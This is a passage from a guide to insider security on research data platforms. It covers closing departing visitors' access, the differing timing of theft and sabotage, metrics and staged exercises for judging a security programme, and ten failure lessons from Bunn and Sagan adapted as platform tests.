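The 98 per cent figure can also hide a larger problem, because a visitor may have a login, a storage key, a code-sharing account, a cloud password and a door badge. If the operator closes each on time with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, it closes all five on time for only about 90 per cent of leavers (0.98^5). About 190 people a year would keep at least one past the deadline.

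*OpenAI engineer's ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Apple filed in July 2026. Apple alleges that an engineer who left for OpenAI kept a company laptop and found that a software bug still let him reach internal file servers, and that a colleague still at Apple helped him get more. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple's allegations are true, closing the engineer's main account was not enough. An operator should try each leaver's old logins and keys the morning after they leave, and tell the project team that the person no longer has permission to see its files.

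People often leave accounts open because something still depends on them. A simulation may be running under the visitor's name, or a nightly program may use their key. Two weeks before the end, the visitor and supervisor should therefore:

- move running jobs, agents and shared files to someone who is staying
- replace every password or key that the visitor knows and others still use
- agree which results the visitor will take, and send them through the usual export check
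- arrange the return of devices and the deletion of copies held elsewhere

If a journal asks for another analysis months later, the operator can open a new two-week account limited to the data needed.

The weeks around a departure deserve closer attention, but theft and sabotage follow different patterns. In the public cases, engineers tended to copy or move files shortly before they resigned, and Apple alleges that some of its staff did the same. Sabotage more often follows an event such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which such events preceded 92 per cent of computer sabotage cases. An operator that ends someone's placement early should therefore close their access at the same time as it tells them.

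For an ordinary departure, a reviewer can compare everything the visitor exported during the stay with the agreed list of results. At ten minutes each, 2,000 reviews a year take about 333 hours. Reviewing only the last fortnight's exports would save some time but miss any data copied earlier in the stay.

### Judging a programme when incidents are rare

A year without a known incident is weak evidence of success. If one arrival in 1,000 caused an incident and the operator noticed half of such incidents, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of noticing no incidents among 2,000 arrivals. The operator therefore needs measures that produce results every year.

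| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staged thefts noticed | Volunteers copy dummy files on secret dates | Volunteers may behave unlike thieves |
| Time to detect and respond | Time each exercise from the first copied file to the pause | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Time to close accounts | Test old logins and keys | One forgotten server can stay open |
| False alarms per user | Analysts record how each alert ended | The rate also falls if analysts stop looking |
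| Research lost or delayed | Count paused days, dropped applications and abandoned projects | People who never applied leave no trace |
| Willingness to report | Ask leavers anonymously, and count reports | More reports may mean more trust or more trouble |

Testers can run a cheap monthly test by opening a planted decoy and timing how long a person, rather than the software, takes to respond. Staged thefts test more of the system but give imprecise results. If analysts notice 16 out of 20, the detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 94 per cent. A rise to 17 the next year would therefore be almost no evidence that detection had improved.

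The people being tested must not know the date in advance or profit from the score. Bunn and Sagan report that a security contractor at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards earned ratings of "outstanding", and the company received $2.2 million in bonuses. On a research platform, someone outside the security team can choose the dates and keep a signed list of the volunteers, so that nobody disciplines a volunteer by mistake. Exercises should never involve accusing a visitor who has not agreed to take part.

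False alarms also affect safety. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system had been raising ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them.

Counting the research lost to a security measure shows which researchers it affected. After its research platform closed, UK Biobank extended existing projects, but researchers whose applications were under review had to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026).

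### Ten failures to test for

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from security failures at nuclear sites and in armies, banks and intelligence agencies. They chose cases in which something went wrong, so the list cannot show how often the same habits did no harm. Many people have disputes at work, for example, but very few sabotage anything. The lessons are more useful as ideas for exercises than as predictions. The tests in the last column adapt them to a research platform.

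| Failure | Example from Bunn and Sagan | Test for a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that it cannot happen here | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her | Cast trusted permanent staff as thieves |
| Relying on background checks | A long-serving Russian worker stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Check that limits still apply to vetted users |
| Missing obvious warnings | Colleagues did not act on Hasan's statements | Submit a test report and time the reply |
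| Ignoring groups | Robbers seized the families of two managers who could jointly open a bank vault | Have two volunteers approve each other's requests |
| Trusting one control | Testers defeated all 120 types of security seal they tried | Switch off one control and repeat a staged theft |
| Neglecting morale | Most saboteurs in one study already seemed disgruntled | Ask leavers whether anyone answered their complaints |
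| Forgetting that insiders learn the controls | The spy Robert Hanssen searched an FBI database for his own name | Review the security team's own searches |
| Assuming that people follow rules | Some nuclear guards slept on duty or carried unloaded guns | Compare written procedures with a normal day |
| Looking only for malice | A CIA director kept secrets on a computer connected to the internet | Stage an honest mistake |
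| Neglecting recovery | A Japanese agency discouraged a nuclear drill based on an earthquake | Restore a damaged dataset from backup |

Test results should also help the operator decide which security rules to remove. Bunn and Sagan cite one security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of a large organisation's security rules are pointless or harmful. They warn that people who encounter senseless rules may start to follow the useful ones only when convenient.
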